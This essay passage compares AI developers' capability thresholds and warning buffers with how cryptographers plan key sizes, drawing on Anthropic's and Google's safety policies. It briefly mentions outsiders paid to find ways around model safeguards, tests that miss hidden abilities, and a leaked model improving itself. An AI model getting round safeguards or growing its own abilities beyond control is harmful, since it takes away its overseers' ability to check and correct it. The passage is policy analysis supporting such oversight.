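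These periods are short, but under the 2023 policy they didn't have to give Anthropic time to build safeguards. The company had promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready, so the buffer only had to keep it from passing the danger level before it stopped. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments. But without a firm promise to pause, a buffer has to last long enough for someone to finish the safeguards.

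Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict "the precise buffer we should require". It replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It also lengthened the interval for testing improvements made after the main training from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test thoroughly.

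*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of that change, accepted six months for the models of the time but warned that this would be too long as models became more dangerous and progress sped up. An ability that doubles every four months grows almost threefold in six months.

Anthropic was right that the factor of six was more precise than the evidence allowed, since nobody knew how much ability it represented. However, dropping the number left outsiders with an informal estimate they can't recalculate. Lenstra and Verheul's assumptions about factoring turned out to be wrong, but they had published them, so others could change a figure and recalculate the table. A rough buffer and an assumed rate of progress would at least let later readers compare the forecast with what happened.

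Other proposals define the buffer differently. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes it by its purpose, which is to raise an alert if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if progress speeds up. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tentatively suggested in *Responsible Scaling* that companies set one threshold at a hundredth of the yearly risk of the next. Nobody can convert that hundredfold margin into months without knowing how fast risk grows with ability.

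### How much warning a buffer gives

Suppose a developer sets an alarm a factor of M below the dangerous level on some scale of ability, and ability on that scale doubles every d months. It must double log₂(M) times to get from the alarm to the danger, so the warning lasts

d × log₂(M) months.

With M = 8 and d = 4, ability has to double three times, which takes 12 months. The table shows how the warning changes with the doubling time. The first two rows use AISI's estimates for hacking tasks.

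| Doubling time | Warning if M = 8 | Warning if M = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 24 months | 48 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 14 months | 28 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |

A developer who chose an eightfold buffer in November 2025 would have expected two years of warning, then learned three months later that it was closer to 14 months, even though neither the alarm nor the danger level had moved. The warning time is proportional to the doubling time but grows only with the logarithm of the buffer, so offsetting a halved doubling time requires squaring the buffer, in this case from 8 to 64.

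The formula also leaves out testing delays and unexpected jumps in capability. If the developer tests every six months, a model may cross the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, leaving only six of the 12 months. Another jump the size of Mythos Preview's would use up seven. The developer would then learn from a single test that the model had passed both the alarm level and the danger level.

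Safeguards can take longer than any of this. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported the conclusions of a 20-person workshop on AI systems that do AI research. They wrote that "most safety practices require over two years of preparation", and that protecting a model's software from the most capable thieves would probably take years of concerted effort. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, and some steps are much faster. A company can restrict access to a model in a day if the model is still only on the company's own computers.

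To give two years of warning when the doubling time is four months, M must be 64. If the developer also allows for six months between tests and a seven-month jump, the total is 37 months, and M must be about 600. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The alarm would have to go off when models can do tasks of a little over three hours. The best models had passed that length by January 2026, when few people would have accepted it as a reason to stop.

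An alarm that early can sensibly trigger preparation but not a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a government-led project, recommends a separate level for each. Developers would have to report an ability well before it reached the level that would stop development or release. Cryptographers similarly deprecate a key size years before they forbid it.

### The case against borrowing from cryptography

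Cryptographers can usually respond to a stronger attacker by lengthening the key, which for a cipher takes little extra computation. An AI developer has no such option once other people have copies of a model. Clymer and colleagues warn that a leaked system can become more capable as its new owners improve it or it improves itself. Withholding a model also gives limited protection, because competitors catch up. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones.

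This is a serious difference, but a longer key doesn't undo every loss in cryptography either, because it can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Mosca's inequality accounts for such messages, and an AI developer could similarly account for the years in which someone might improve a stolen model. Both calculations suggest starting to prepare before the danger is visible.

The danger level is also less definite in AI than in cryptography. Factoring a 2048-bit number takes the same work whoever owns the key. A model's help with a weapon may matter little to an expert and a great deal to a beginner, and the harm also depends on how well the target can defend itself. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this by defining its safety levels relative to the surrounding risk, so a model that needed strict protections could later move to a lower level if defenses against biological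 or hacking attacks improved.

That makes thresholds harder to score, but it also gives defenders something like a longer key. If they repair enough software that a certain attack requires four times as much ability, an eightfold buffer becomes a 32-fold one. If AI ability doubles every four months, the warning time increases from 12 months to 20. Defenders gain this time only if the defenses are in place before the model is available, and AI may also help attackers find new weaknesses in those defenses.

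Tests of AI models can miss abilities that better prompting would reveal. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could establish a true upper limit on what a model can do. Google notes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out an ability, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. Cryptographers face the same problem, but they have decades of results showing how much attacks on older schemes have improved. Few AI models stay in use long enough for a similar record to accumulate.

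Finally, there is no agreed scale for measuring AI capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic 25% on defining its thresholds in numbers. The review found one threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI research, quite precise, but Anthropic had not said how it would measure that acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a common scale by combining results from tests of very different difficulty. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

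If capabilities are measured on a scale, a threshold can be defined by a formula. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that a company has crossed the threshold for accelerating research when its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate for at least three months. If the baseline were 0.55 units a year, the threshold would be 2.75 units a year, or about 0.69 units in three months. That is more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Anyone with the scores could check whether a company had crossed the threshold, which is a clear advantage over leaving the decision to the company's executives. But the formula would confirm an acceleration only after it had happened, and it would be useful only if the scale measured the right abilities.

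Cryptanalysis may be unusually easy to forecast. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) calls it "uniquely suited to autonomous intelligence" because its goals are exact and a program can check an attack immediately, while other sciences depend on ambiguous measures or slow laboratory work. If cryptographers' forecasts were off by large factors even with such clear results, forecasters of biological or political dangers should expect to do worse.

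### Planning without proof

A defender of the comparison can answer that cryptography has no firm foundation either. AI Frontiers cites five worlds that the theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, which differ in what kinds of hard problem exist. In one of them, Minicrypt, secret-key ciphers and digital signatures are possible, but strangers cannot securely agree on a key in public. Nobody has proved that the real world isn't Minicrypt. Cryptographers rely on public-key schemes anyway and manage the risk by stating their assumptions, inviting attacks on them and preparing replacements.

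This reply shows that a field can plan carefully without proof, but it doesn't show that AI developers can plan as well as cryptographers. A cryptographer can name the problem that must stay hard and the number of steps that would count as a break. An AI developer can assume that a model cannot meaningfully help a beginner make a weapon, but two experts could disagree, given the same evidence, about whether that assumption had failed.

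AI Frontiers calls the present situation "somewhat analogous" to 1994, when Shor published his algorithm and nobody had a quantum computer to run it. Researchers began to design resistant schemes almost immediately. The article argues that people should prepare for superhuman AI mathematicians before they exist. It is about the future of encryption, so it supports early preparation more directly than it supports any method of predicting other AI abilities.

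*AI safety mindset*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes an older comparison about how engineers think. It starts from Schneier's remark that the security mindset "involves thinking about how things can be made to fail". A cryptographer designs against an intelligent opponent who will look for any flaw. The essay argues that designing an AI smarter than its makers is hard in a similar way, because the system may find ways to reach its goal that they never considered. This is a good reason to test safeguards against determined attackers, but it doesn't help anyone estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

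*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for governments to act. If that is right, any plan that waits for a reliable forecast will fail. A rule like Mosca's is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't need an arrival date.

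### Institutions worth copying

RSA Laboratories published its challenge numbers years before anyone could factor them, so nobody could adjust the target afterward. AI tests could have the same advantage if an independent body fixed the tasks and the passing score in advance. The body couldn't publish tasks about weapons, and models might learn any public tasks during training. But it could publish a hash of the test and show reviewers the test later, so they could confirm it hadn't changed. An unbeaten challenge would still be weak evidence of safety, just as the unclaimed prizes for breaking SIKE were weak evidence that it was secure.

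Open competitions work better for testing safeguards than for testing dangerous abilities. In NIST's competitions, teams submit designs and then spend years trying to break one another's. AI developers could submit the filters meant to stop a model from helping with an attack, and outsiders could try to get around them. Anthropic already pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it aims to make its own testers better at this than all those outsiders combined.

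AI models can now take part as attackers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) presents its tasks as both a forecasting tool and a way to test new ciphers before anyone uses them. Two of the models it tested, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, independently found the same attack on SpoC, which suggests that developers could have caught the flaw by running either one. Competitions don't remove all weak designs early, though, as SIKE showed.

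Cryptographers also try to build systems in which users can replace an algorithm without replacing everything else. For AI, this means being able to withdraw a model and return to an earlier one. Anthropic planned for this in its 2023 policy by promising to keep customers' existing models available during a pause in training. A developer can withdraw only models that run on its own computers. A hospital or power company that depends on a single model would also need to practice the change, because an untested switch may take too long.

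AI Frontiers recommends building a fallback for encryption before anyone needs it, because one standardized in a hurry would probably be worse. If public-key encryption failed, trusted intermediaries could hand out secret keys, perhaps on physical cards like the SIM cards in phones. The system could require any three of five intermediaries, each in a different country, to cooperate, so that one corrupt intermediary couldn't read everyone's messages.

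Of these practices, AI companies have copied independent review most directly. Under its current policy, Anthropic must choose reviewers with no financial interest in the company, and it asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewers may state disagreements, judge whether the company has hidden too much, and criticize its conduct. The group that reviewed the lattice papers in November had an easier job because other cryptographers could read the same papers and check its reasoning. After Anthropic redacted parts of its November study, METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

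Cryptographers can partly solve this problem too, with zero-knowledge proofs like the one for the Google-led team's withheld quantum circuit. A developer might one day use a similar proof to show that a secret model had achieved a certain score on a secret test. The proof would cover only the score, so experts would still have to decide whether a model with that score was dangerous.
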